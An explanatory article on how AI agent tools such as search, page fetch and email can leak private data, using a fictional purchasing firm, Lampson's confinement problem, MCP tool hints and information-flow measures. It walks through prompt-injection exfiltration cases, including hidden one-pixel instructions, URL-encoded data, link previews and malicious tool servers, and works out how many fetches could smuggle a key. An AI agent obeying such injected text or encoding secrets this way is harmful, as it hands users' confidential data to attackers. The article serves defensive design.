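# Agent tools that must send data out: sorting and narrowing search, web fetch and email

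## Why some tools cannot be sealed off

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works on a task over several steps, and at each step either answers or acts. It acts through tools, which are functions that search the web, open a page, read a file, query a database or send an email. The model produces only text, so to use a tool it writes a tool call containing the tool's name and its inputs. The software around the model then runs the call and returns the result.

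Many agents get their tools from tool servers, which are programs often written by a third party. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to these servers. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tool calls, gives an example in which a server offers a tool named get_weather, with a one-line description and one required input, a city name or zip code. When a user asks about the weather in New York, the model picks the tool based on that description and writes a call with "New York" as the location. The server replies with a line of text giving the temperature and sky conditions.

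That reply goes into the model's context, the text it works from when writing its next step. The context also holds the user's request, the developer's instructions and earlier tool results. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the application pools the tools of every connected server into one registry and adds each result to the conversation. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a draft contract in her mailbox with a supplier's published terms. One tool fetches the contract, another fetches the supplier's web page, and both texts go into the same context. Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Whoever wrote the supplier's page has therefore put text in the same context as the contract,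 and the model's next tool call may draw on both.

An outward channel is any path by which a tool call lets someone outside the system learn something. Its reader is anyone who can observe what it carries, such as a search company, a website's owner, the recipient of an email, or the public. Some tools have an outward channel only because of how someone built them, but others need one to work.

### The confinement problem

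Computer scientists met this difficulty long before language models. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) considers a program, the customer, that hands data to another program, the service, which may be untrustworthy. Access controls can keep the service away from everything the customer has not granted, but the service needs some data as input and could leak it. Lampson observed that a service that does its job badly produces wrong output, which the customer can use as evidence to claim restitution. A service that passes the input to its owner generally leaves no sign. Confinement means ensuring that a program given private data cannot pass it to anyone not entitled to it, which in Lampson's setting is anyone but the caller.

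Lampson's list of possible leaks begins with the obvious ones. A service with memory can store the data until its owner calls it. It can also write the data to a file its owner can open, or send it in a message to a program its owner controls. Other leaks are less obvious. The service can encode the data in the bill for its work, since the owner must get a copy. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in speed. This last method may be very slow, but Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the data through as long as the effect is not zero.

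He sorted the routes into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the service can write to and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service needs to do its job, such as the bill. Covert channels, such as the service's effect on the machine's load, are not meant for communication at all. An agent has a counterpart for each. A shared document that the agent edits and outsiders can open is a storage channel, the text of a search query is a legitimate channel, and the timing or order of page requests is a covert channel.

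Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He thought it sufficient but quite impractical, because it must also forbid requests to the operating system, which can carry a signal even when they look innocent. A looser rule, transitivity, lets the program call others that are either trusted or themselves confined. Both rules assume that the program keeps nothing in memory from one call to the next.

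For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller must determine everything that the confined program puts into them. A customer could even determine her own bill, which Lampson admitted sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the amount from them, and the service can refuse the job, as with purchase orders in industry. The bill still reaches the service's owner, but the service chose nothing in it and so cannot use it to signal what it saw. For covert channels, the operating system has to enforce the caller's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. This may use a lot of computing resources. For customers who will accept some leakage, Lampson mentioned a less demanding option, limiting how much the channel can carry.

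### A calculator and a search tool

Lampson's scheme applies to an agent in two ways. The tool server is a service to the agent, and the agent is a service to its user, who lets it read her mail and expects it not to pass on the contents.

One of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) example tools adds two numbers. It can run in total isolation on the user's own machine, in a process with no network access, because it needs no memory and no other program, and its only output returns to the caller. It has no legitimate outward channel to mask, though someone already running a program on the machine could conceivably read a covert channel through the machine's load. But MCP servers can also be remote, and an adder on a stranger's server receives both numbers, which can stand for anything under a code agreed in advance.

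Some remote servers are designed to store data between calls, so they fail even the requirement of having no memory. MCP has no sessions, so a server that must remember a shopping cart stores the contents itself and gives the model an identifier to send with later calls. The server's owner then holds whatever the model put in the cart.

A web search cannot run under total isolation, because the search company must receive a query to return results. Transitivity fails too, because the user cannot confine the search company's computers and must trust them or go without. The user could satisfy masking by typing the query herself, but then she is using an ordinary search engine and the agent has added little. Much of the agent's usefulness lies in writing queries after it has read the contract. Anyone with a price list can compute a bill without seeing the customer's data, but a good query about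 a contract depends on what the contract contains. The same holds for a page fetch, which needs an address, and for an email, which needs a recipient and a text.

The remaining option is to limit how much the channel can leak. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut its leak to a few bits or tens of bits, while getting to zero would take more far-reaching measures. A free-text search query is much less restricted than a bill, and each restriction added to narrow the search tool risks making its results worse.

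### Reading a page sends a message

A tool that cannot change anything can still send private data out, so checking only for changes is not enough to approve it. MCP servers may attach hints to their tools, including one that marks a tool as read-only. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, this hint means that the tool does not modify its environment, and an agent's software might respond to it by skipping the confirmation dialog. Searching the web and opening a page modify nothing, so tools that do either can truthfully carry the hint and may send private data out without confirmation.

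A separate hint marks tools that deal with an open world of outside parties. The documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# library gives web search as an example of an open tool and memory access as an example of a closed one. This hint is more relevant, but the blog post treats it largely as a warning about what a tool may bring back, and a single yes-or-no value cannot distinguish a weather lookup from an email. The hints also come from the server, whose author can lie. For anyone who needs a guarantee against data theft, the post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running the tool in an enclosure with restricted access).

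HTTP, the protocol browsers and agents use to request pages, classes an ordinary page request as "safe", meaning that the requester asks for no change at the other end. The term doesn't cover what the request itself discloses. Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke (2022) warn in *HTTP Semantics* that an address built from information the user provided may disclose sensitive data.

To fetch a page, an agent has to send the site the page's address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log these addresses, and gives the example of an address on an attacker's site that ends in "collect?data=" followed by something private. The part after the question mark is a standard way to pass a value to a site. If the agent requests that address, the site's owner can read the private data in the log, even if the page that comes back is blank.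 The user may not notice, since software often makes such requests in the background to load an embedded image or preview a link.

A page request is in effect a message, because its address can hold a good deal of text. Some vendors therefore control who may write the address. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude API* that Anthropic's web fetch tool will not open addresses the model has composed itself.

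### Accidental and induced leakage

The Model Context Protocol specification advises software to show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", which covers two quite different kinds of event.

Accidental leakage happens when an agent sends out private data because it seems useful for the task, with no attacker steering it. Suppose the user with the contract asks whether one of its clauses is usual in her industry. A specific query tends to find better matches, so the agent sends the search company the clause word for word, including the supplier's name and the agreed price.

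Induced leakage occurs when an attacker's text or a hostile tool causes an agent to send out private data. It usually happens through prompt injection, in which someone places text in content the agent will read and the model follows it as an instruction. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user herself tricks the model. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker may have had no contact with her beyond publishing a page.

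The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a case in Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how a web page offering an integration guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. The agent read them, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used its browser to send both to a malicious site. The design error was to let an agent that could read credentials open an address that a stranger's page supplied. In his 2025 essay, Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in other products and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

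A hostile tool can steal data without using a web page. *ContextLeak* (2026) studies an attacker who publishes a tool on a public platform and waits for a user to install it. The attacker wants the agent to choose this tool and pass it the agent's context, or some representation of that context, as input. Since the attacker knows which agent the victim uses, he can test the attack beforehand on the same agent with simulated users. The tool call itself sends out the data, so the attack needs no further step.

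The measures described later often stop one kind of leakage but not the other. In accidental leakage, the data usually goes to the tool's ordinary recipient in plain wording, and nobody is trying to get it past a check, so telling the model to leave names and prices out of its queries may help a great deal. That instruction helps much less against an attacker, who can have the model split up, reword or encode the data and can try to choose who receives it. Blocking unfamiliar sites removes many of the places where an attacker could collect data, but it doesn't stop the contract price from going to the search company, which is on the permitted list.

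### The lethal trifecta

Induced leakage is possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta and argues that it lets an attacker easily trick the agent into fetching the data and sending it over. If any one of the three is missing, the theft fails because the attacker has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no way to receive the data.

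The three parts need not come from three tools. An email account supplies the first two by itself, because it holds private messages and anyone can write to it. Willison's example of a single server with all three is GitHub's official MCP server. It could read public issues, which an attacker might have filed, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could expose the private material. More often, the user combines the three parts without noticing. The Model Context Protocol post notes that people routinely use several servers in one session, so the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Whether an email search tool is safe depends on what other tools the agent has, so an audit that approves tools one at a time will miss this risk.

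Private data is hard to remove because it is usually the reason for having the agent. Untrusted content is hard to avoid once an agent reads email or the web, and filtering it is unreliable. Willison criticizes products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, which he counts as a failing grade in web security. The criticism is justified, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something gets through. The remaining part is the agent's ability to send data out, which Willison (2026), in a later post, *OpenAI Help*, calls by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. A limit on outgoing requests can also be a fixed rule in ordinary software, with no language model for an attacker to persuade.

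That post was prompted by Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound network requests. OpenAI says that even with the setting on, injected instructions can still arrive in a cached web page or an uploaded file and affect the model's behavior and the accuracy of its answers. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said that the setting reduces functionality somewhat and is meant for people at elevated risk. Willison inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

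Accidental leakage is a second reason to control the data an agent sends out. An agent that reads only its user's own documents, and no untrusted content, can still put a contract price into a search query.

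## Sorting an agent's tools by what they must send and to whom

Halden Pumps, an invented company, buys its castings from a supplier named Corrigan. Halden has decided to drop Corrigan when their contract ends in June and has told nobody outside the firm. If Corrigan learned this early, it could put Halden's orders at the back of the queue. Rival foundries that found out could also raise their prices, because Halden needs a replacement by a fixed date.

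The buyer in charge of the change works with an AI agent, a purchasing assistant with five tools. One reads contracts from the firm's document store, and the other four search the web, fetch suppliers' pages, look up exchange rates and send email. The assistant has to know about the plan to be of much use, so the secret is in its context whenever it calls a tool. Four of the five tools send something out, but a currency lookup endangers the secret far less than an email does, so Halden needs a way to tell such tools apart before deciding which ones the assistant may have.

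### Five questions to ask of each tool

Halden first has to decide where its system ends, because a channel is outward only relative to a boundary. The Model Context Protocol maintainers note in a blog post that "external" might mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. Halden puts its own network and the company that hosts the assistant's model inside the boundary. The host receives the whole context at every step, so a tool call reveals nothing new to it. Halden had to decide whether to trust the host before giving the assistant any private data.

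Sorting starts by asking whether each tool would still do its job if no data left the system. The contract reader would, because it opens a file on Halden's servers and returns the text. Halden can therefore run it in a process with no network access.

Most published tool servers would probably fail. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *AgentBound*, had language models read the code of 296 of the most popular MCP servers in a public directory and list the capabilities each one needs. The lists included outgoing network access for 83.1 percent of the servers. Two of the researchers wrote their own lists for 48 of the servers, and the generated lists matched theirs on 96.5 percent of the individual entries. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the code of 2,562 servers from another directory for network calls and found them in 1,438,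 or 56 percent. This figure may be lower because their scan skipped the outside libraries that servers rely on, or because their sample included many little-used servers.

Neither survey shows whether a server needs the network for its function or where its requests go. In both, a server that connects only to a database inside the firm counts the same as one that posts on social media. Still, banning network use would exclude most available servers, so the next step is to distinguish among those that use it.

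The exchange-rate tool needs to send only two currency codes, say those for the euro and the Polish zloty, and a date if the buyer wants a past rate. The minimum depends on the job, and the tool's input field may accept far more than that. The weather tool in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification takes its location as plain text, so it would accept a paragraph of a contract as readily as "New York". The specification requires servers to validate their inputs, but a remote server can do that only after it has received the text. When the server's owner can read what is sent, Halden's own software therefore has to reject unneeded text before sending it.

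The least that a search must send is harder to state, and removing the names may not hide the secret. A query for foundries that could take over a particular valve housing by June mentions neither Halden nor Corrigan, but anyone who knows who casts that housing can guess the secret. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty when measuring leakage from agents in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, because counting only exact copies of private text missed some disclosures that an attacker could use.

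The data a tool sends out often has more readers than the tool's name suggests. If the search tool runs on a third party's server, that third party reads each query before the search company does. An email reaches its recipient, the companies that run the mail servers, and anyone to whom the recipient forwards it. Everyone who can open a shared document can read what a tool writes to it. The contract-reading tool handles the most sensitive text but has no outside reader. Huang and colleagues distinguish the private items a system uses internally from those an attacker can recover from what he observes, and they argue for judging risk by the observable channels. Their attacker questions the agent directly, but the distinction also applies to someone who receives the data a tool sends.

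Some tools send data to a recipient fixed by the tool's author, while others send it to whichever recipient the call's arguments specify. The exchange-rate tool has the rate service's address in its code, and nothing the model puts in a call changes it. A page fetch goes to the address in the call, and an email goes to the recipient the call names. Since the model writes those arguments, an attacker whose text the model follows can choose who receives the data. An auditor has to check every argument, including the optional ones. A spending-report tool that accepts an address to notify when the report is ready also sends email, whatever its name.

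If the call chooses the reader, an attacker can be that reader, because anyone can set up a website or a mailbox. If the tool's author chose the reader, the attacker has to be the author or break into the service. Bühler and colleagues describe a malicious server whose author is the attacker. It offers map lookups under a harmless description, but when the agent asks for details of a place, the code assembles a different network address from a list of character codes and contacts that address instead of Google's. Halden should therefore count a reader as fixed only if something outside the tool, such as a network rule, restricts the tool to the declared address.

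Someone can be an attacker in this sense without planting any instructions. Corrigan is the outsider Halden most wants to keep uninformed, and it can read its own website's log. If the assistant fetches Corrigan's page on early termination from Halden's network, Corrigan may recognise the visit as Halden's and correctly infer the reason for it.

### Five classes of tool

A tool that doesn't need to send data out needs no outward channel and belongs in a sealed process. The class of any other tool depends on whether the agent can choose the recipient and whether the task requires free text. A weather or currency lookup has a fixed recipient and a small set of inputs. A search has a fixed recipient but requires free text. A web fetch lets the agent choose the recipient. Email, public posts and web forms let the agent choose the recipient and write the text.

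Fetching a page differs from sending an email, even though a web address can also carry text. A fetch tool only needs to request addresses that already exist, so Halden could stop the assistant from inventing addresses and filling them with private data while keeping most of the tool's usefulness. An email tool exists to send newly written text, so limiting it to existing text would make it useless.

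| Tool | Least that must leave | Outside reader | Who chooses the reader | Could an attacker be the reader? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract reader | Nothing | None | Nobody | No | No channel needed |
| Exchange-rate lookup | Two currency codes | The rate service | The tool's author | Only a hostile author or an intruder at the service | Fixed reader, small set of inputs |
| Web search | A query | The search company | The tool's author | Only a hostile author or an intruder at the company | Fixed reader, free text |
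| Page fetch | The address of an existing page | The site's owner | The call | Yes, and Corrigan is one of the readers | Reader chosen by the call |
| Email | A recipient and a text | The recipient and anyone who gets a forwarded copy | The call | Yes | Reader and free text both chosen |

A tool's class depends on which calls Halden permits, so the same program can fall into different classes. An email tool that can write only to the buyer has a fixed reader and free text, like a search. An exchange-rate tool whose input field accepts any string also belongs with search, until someone restricts the field to currency codes.

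The table also leaves out what each tool brings in. The contract reader gives the agent the secret that the other four tools could send, and supplier pages and email replies can contain an attacker's instructions.

### Channels the function does not need

Many tools send more than their job requires. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, describe a weather tool whose description mentions only the forecast. Its code also saves the city to a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. Removing the analytics report would not change the forecast. The developer may have meant no harm and wanted the data for later recommendations.

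Reports of this kind are telemetry, data about a program's use that the program sends to its maker. Telemetry is an incidental channel, meaning the tool works without it, and Halden should switch it off or block it before working on the channels the tool needs. A hostile author can add an incidental channel on purpose, as one did with an email plugin that copied users' messages to him.

Software updates are another incidental channel. A tool that checks for a new version each time it runs reveals to its maker when Halden uses it. Halden needs updates for their security fixes, but it can choose when to install them and do so outside any session with private data. Similarly, the sandbox that Bühler and colleagues built installs the server's package from the public registry first, then blocks network access to everything except the approved addresses.

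Automatic link previews are easier to overlook because the messaging app makes the request. When the assistant's reply to the buyer in a chat app such as Slack contains a link, the app immediately fetches the linked page to show a title and a thumbnail. If an injected instruction has made the model write a link to an attacker's site with private data in the address, that fetch sends the data to the attacker before the buyer clicks anything. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes the problem in Slack and Discord. The design error is that the app treats a link written by a model the same as a link pasted by a colleague.

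The fix is a single setting that turns off link previews. Software that posts to Slack can turn off link and media previews for each message, a remedy that Willison credits to the security researcher Johann Rehberger. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through messaging apps, was exposed in its default configuration for Telegram. Turning previews off in OpenClaw's configuration file stopped the data from reaching PromptArmor's test site. The buyer loses the thumbnail and title, but the link still works, so the attacker could still get the data if she clicks it.

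### What openWorldHint can sort

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already gives tool authors a label relevant to this sorting, `openWorldHint`. Three other hints cover whether a tool is read-only, whether its changes are destructive and whether repeating a call is harmless. Under the specification, clients (the software that connects an agent to a server) should assume that an unlabelled tool makes changes, may destroy things and reaches the open world.

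For the purchasing assistant, an honest author would mark the contract reader as closed and the other four tools as open. The read-only hint separates email from the rest, because sending a message changes something. The exchange-rate lookup, the search and the page fetch still share the same labels, open and read-only, although the lookup sends two currency codes to a single company and the page fetch can send a paragraph to any website.

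Outreach's *Tool Annotations* shows how broad the open-world group becomes. Outreach, which sells software to sales teams, marks all its MCP tools as open-world because they reach its own backend. The label is accurate, since the backend lies beyond the server. But these tools send data to a single company that the customer has already chosen to trust, and a tool that contacts strangers would carry the same label.

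The coarseness matters once someone bases a rule on it. The maintainers' post suggests, as one possible policy, blocking open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data. At Halden, that would block search, page fetches, exchange-rate lookups and email as soon as the assistant opened a contract, which is usually its first step. With the five classes, Halden could block page fetches after that point but keep the exchange-rate lookup.

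Several people have proposed more labels. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a post from the makers of an MCP tool proxy, mentions a suggested egressHint for tools that can send data externally, along with hints for access to private data and for reversible effects. A hint about sending would be more relevant than one about openness, but four of Halden's five tools would still carry it. In March 2026 the maintainers listed five formal proposals for new annotations or related features, none yet adopted. Under its Model Context Protocol charter, the group that reviews such proposals can make recommendations but cannot make binding changes to the specification.

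### Why a tool's own label is no guarantee

A finer label would still come from the tool's author. When the MCP community first discussed these hints, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore all hints from untrusted servers. The specification settled on a compromise: every label is a hint, and clients must treat it as untrusted unless the server is trusted. According to the maintainers' post, most clients treat a server as trusted if the user installed it. Those clients therefore trust a stranger's server as much as one that the firm wrote itself.

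Tools often have no label at all. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and collected 98,291 tools, of which 26.0 percent carried none of the four hints. That share would have been higher without one publisher, which accounted for 45.0 percent of the tools and filled in all four hints on every one, evidently from a template. Among the remaining tools, 47.2 percent had no hints. The count covers only servers that answered over the network, and Trofimov and Novikov called none of the tools, so they did not test whether the existing hints are true.

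Shi and colleagues compared tools' stated behavior with their actual behavior, though they examined names, input definitions and written descriptions rather than hints. They used a language model to check the descriptions of 17,030 tools, taken from Python servers in several MCP marketplaces, against the underlying code. The model found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, and 35 percent of the 2,214 servers studied had at least one such tool. Most mismatches concerned function, such as a described capability that the code lacked. About a quarter were undeclared side effects, a category that combines hidden data transfers, heavy resource use and unannounced changes to files.

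One tool was described as converting a local PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. An auditor who relied on the description would have put the tool in the class that needs no channel, and the first contract Halden's assistant converted would have gone to that service. Nothing in the case suggests malice. Shi and colleagues attribute many mismatches to ordinary causes such as stale documentation and code that changed after its description was written.

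Their count is probably low. The researchers checked 200 of the model's flags and 200 of its passes by hand, and found 8 wrong flags and 5 missed mismatches. At 5 misses per 200 passes, the model would have missed nearly 400 mismatches among the roughly 15,000 tools it passed.

Halden can still treat a declared open-world label as a reason to tighten the controls, because an author gains little by overstating what a tool sends. Before relaxing the controls on a tool labeled closed-world, Halden needs evidence that doesn't depend on the author. The easiest way to get it is to run the tool with the network blocked and see whether it still works.

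### Lockdown Mode's risk tiers for apps

OpenAI, rather than the tool's author, does the labelling. Its *Lockdown Mode* help page sorts apps, the outside services connected to ChatGPT, into two tiers for administrators of managed workspaces. They can choose which apps, and which actions within an app, their members may use while the mode is on. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that administrators have this finer control because some critical workflows rely on apps.

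The tiers are high and medium risk, with no low tier. They depend on whether the administrator trusts the app, whether the action reads or writes, and who can see the effect of a write. Any action by an untrusted app is high risk. So is a write by a trusted app if the administrator cannot confirm that the result stays hidden from a malicious actor. Reads by trusted apps are medium risk, as are their writes when only trusted people can see the results. Sources that the administrator has indexed in advance are also medium risk. They reduce outbound requests because ChatGPT consults the index instead of contacting the provider. OpenAI recommends against high-risk actions and advises caution with medium-risk ones.

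These criteria are much closer to Halden's than openWorldHint is, because they depend on who can observe the result. An email tool that can write to anyone is in the high tier. If Halden restricts it to colleagues who already know about the plan, it moves to medium, just as it would move to a safer class in the table. The contract reader is also in medium, although it has no outward channel, because OpenAI counts a trusted app's read actions as possible sources of data to steal as well as possible ways to send data out.

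In a managed workspace, turning on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does not disable every app, and the administrator has to judge each one. On personal accounts, OpenAI's software blocks live access to outside services and write actions when they conflict with the mode's protections. OpenAI says enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of capabilities may still pose risks.

OpenAI rates a trusted app's reads as a less dangerous way for data to get out than its writes, reasoning that reads create no side effects. That holds as long as only the app's operator sees the request. A read that opened any address supplied in the call would break this assumption, and OpenAI handles web browsing separately, by limiting it to cached pages. The tiers also concern theft by a malicious actor, so they give little guidance on accidental leaks. For example, a search query that reveals the plan to drop Corrigan falls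 in the same medium tier as a request for the price of the zloty, because both are reads by a trusted app.

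## Working out how much a permitted channel can carry

Halden's exchange-rate lookup and its web search each send text to one fixed company, but an attacker could send far more information through the search. A channel's capacity is the most information, in bits, that it can carry in one call or one session.

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose the assistant can open either of two pages on a website, and an attacker's injected text has told it to open the first if Halden is leaving Corrigan and the second if not. The site's owner can read the answer in his log, so the call has carried one bit. A choice among four pages can answer two yes-or-no questions, and a choice among eight can answer three, because each doubling of the options adds one answer. A call that picks one of N options therefore carries at most log2(N) bits,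 where log2(N) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to N. This number need not be whole. For example, a choice among six pages carries up to 2.58 bits.

Two options count separately only if the reader can tell them apart. If Halden's software puts every query into lower case before sending it, "Valve" and "valve" count as one option.

The limits of the calls in a session add up. If each of two calls can fetch any one of four pages, there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible sequences, which can carry at most log2(16) = 4 bits, or 2 per call.

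*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same formula to agents. If nothing garbles the message, an auditor can find the capacity by counting the possible outputs and taking the logarithm. Later processing can never increase the information in a message, so if a check between the model and the network lets through only N different calls, each call carries at most log2(N) bits, whatever an attacker persuades the model to write.

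### What a key costs to steal

Data is often encrypted with a 128-bit key, a random number that lets anyone who has it read the data. The table shows how many calls an attacker would need to get one out of Halden's assistant through various channels. I assume that the free address has 2,000 characters from an alphabet of 64 symbols, at log2(64) = 6 bits each, and that the query has ten words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. I also assume that the rate service covers 30 currencies, which makes 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs, and that any optional date falls within the last ten years, or about 3,650 days.

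| What one call can choose | Options per call | Most bits per call | Calls for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free address of 2,000 characters | 64^2000 | 12,000 | 1 |
| A ten-word query | 10,000^10 | 132.9 | 1 |
| A currency pair and a date | 3,175,500 | 21.6 | 6 |
| One of 1,000 fixed pages | 1,000 | 9.97 | 13 |
| A currency pair | 870 | 9.76 | 14 |
| One of 36 fixed pages | 36 | 5.17 | 25 |

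Thirty-six pages are enough to give every letter and digit its own page. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes this trick as still viable against one vendor's restriction on addresses.

The free address has room for 93 such keys. Limiting the assistant to 36 pages cuts what a call can carry by a factor of more than 2,000. Sending one key would then take 25 fetches in a row from one site, which are easier to notice than a single fetch. The optional date more than doubles what a currency lookup can carry, so if the buyer never needs past rates, Halden should remove the field. The ten-word query can hold a whole key, but the key would go to the search company, which helps an attacker only if he can read what the company receives.

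Short secrets are much harder to protect this way. If Halden has 30 suppliers, the name of the one it is dropping is log2(30) = 4.91 bits, which fits into a single call on every row of the table. An attacker without a list of suppliers would need the name spelled out, and "Corrigan" would take eight fetches with one page per letter. A yes or no takes one call with two options. The limit of 36 pages slows the theft of a key twenty-five-fold, but it does not protect the fact Halden most wants to hide, which is the supplier it is dropping.

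A limit on the number of calls has the same weakness. Ten fetches, each to one of 36 pages, carry at most 51.7 bits. That is far too few for the key, but a ten-digit phone number needs only 33.2 bits and could be sent in seven fetches.

### What the reader actually learns

The table gives ceilings, and honest use stays well below them. If the buyer asks for the price of the zloty every morning, the rate service soon learns nothing from the request. An ordinary English query carries much less than 132.9 bits because its words are partly predictable from one another. The ceiling is still the right figure for induced leakage, because an attacker can choose a code that uses every option. For accidental leakage, Halden needs to know what a reader could infer from the calls the assistant would normally make.

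Researchers in quantitative information flow study how much a program's visible output reveals about its secret input. Ideally, the output would not depend on the secret at all, but this is impossible for many useful programs. For example, a password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible password.

Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), measures leakage by the reader's chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try, which he calls its vulnerability, V. Before the reader sees anything, his best guess is the likeliest value of the secret S, so V(S) is the probability of that value. After he sees an output O, he makes the best guess for that output, and V(S|O) is his chance of being right, averaged over the outputs. Smith converts each chance into bits as log2(1/V), a quantity known as min-entropy, and defines the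 leakage as the min-entropy before minus the min-entropy after:

leakage = log2(1/V(S)) − log2(1/V(S|O)) = log2(V(S|O) / V(S))

Suppose a rival foundry knows that Halden will drop one of its 30 suppliers and thinks them all equally likely, so its chance of guessing the right one is 1/30. The assistant then opens one of five pages, depending on which group of six the supplier belongs to, and the foundry sees which page. Its chance rises fivefold, to 1/6, so the leakage is log2(5) = 2.32 bits, the same figure that counting the options gives. Smith proved that the two figures always agree when the secret is uniformly distributed and the program involves no randomness. In other cases the leakage can be lower but never higher, so a call with N options multiplies the reader's chance of a correct first guess by at most N.

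Earlier work mostly used Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty, and Smith showed how an average can mislead. He compared two programs that handle a 128-bit key. One reveals the whole key an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise. The other always reveals the last 17 bits. By Shannon entropy the first leaks 16.2 bits and the second 17, so the second looks worse, even though it always leaves 111 bits to guess and the first sometimes leaves none. Min-entropy puts the leak at about 125 bits for the first and 17 for the second. An agent that behaves well in seven sessions and pastes a key into a web address in the eighth is like the first program, and an average would understate its leak.

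Smith's paper also warns about adding up the leakage from separate calls. A password guess and a question about whether a secret number lies above some value each have two possible answers, so each leaks one bit. But twenty password guesses divide the possible secrets into at most 21 groups, so together they leak at most 4.4 bits, while twenty well-chosen above-or-below questions divide them into more than a million groups and leak the full 20 bits. The sum over a session is therefore a safe upper limit, but it can greatly overestimate the total.

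### A bit can be worth a great deal

None of these measures accounts for how much harm a disclosure would do. Suppose Corrigan thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Halden will leave. If one page request then settles the question, the chance that Corrigan guesses correctly rises from 90 to 100 percent. Smith's formula gives a leakage of log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits, and the Shannon measure gives 0.47. Halden has leaked less than half a bit by either measure, but if Corrigan learns that Halden is leaving, it will put Halden's orders at the back of the queue. The assistant could send 12,000 bits of a published brochure without harming anyone.

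Min-entropy measures only how likely an attacker is to guess the secret on the first try, and Smith acknowledged that it is hard to make one number cover different threats. He compared a program that sometimes reveals the whole secret with one that always reveals all but the last three bits. Their min-entropy leakage is almost the same, but the second program is clearly worse if the attacker can guess several times, and the first may be worse if a wrong guess raises an alarm.

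Halden needs a list of the secrets in the assistant's context, with the size of each, alongside its table of channels. Capacity limits are useful for long secrets, such as keys, customer files and whole contracts. For short ones, Halden has to keep the secret out of the context or make sure the reader is someone it trusts.

### Measuring real web traffic

The calculation is easy when a tool offers a fixed list of choices. A page request is harder to measure because it also carries headers, such as the browser's version and preferred language, and most of these repeat from one request to the next. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP* (2008), Borders and Prakash proposed working out what request an outsider would expect and counting only the differences. They continued this work in *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009), and the details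 are in Borders's patent application of the same year, *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*.

Their software uses the protocol's rules, the earlier requests and the pages that servers have already returned. It lists every link on those pages, running the pages' scripts where these build links. If a request matches a link, the software counts 2 bits for the kind of link and log2(n) bits for the choice among the n links of that kind. If the address differs from the nearest link, it adds the edit distance, which is the size of the changes that turn one into the other. A tick box counts for at most one bit, and text that the user types counts in full. The software also adds bits for the timing of the request. A click on one of 32 links within three seconds of the previous request counts as 13 bits, with 2 for the kind of link, 5 for the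 choice of link and 6 for the timing.

Borders tried the method on 507,505 requests that ten volunteers made over 30 days. It reduced the average request from 980 bytes to 15.8, compared with 132 for an ordinary compression program. He also hid a 100-kilobyte leak in a day's browsing, which barely showed in the raw traffic but stood out after the discount.

An average of 15.8 bytes is 126 bits, nearly enough to carry a 128-bit key in every request. A minority of large requests pulls that average up. Requests that matched a link usually came to a few bytes, while many that didn't match came to a few hundred, often because a script or plug-in had built an address that the software could not reproduce. The method deliberately overestimates by counting any data it cannot account for as a possible leak. On a simple blog, where almost every address matched a link, the average was 1.9 bytes, or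 about 15 bits.

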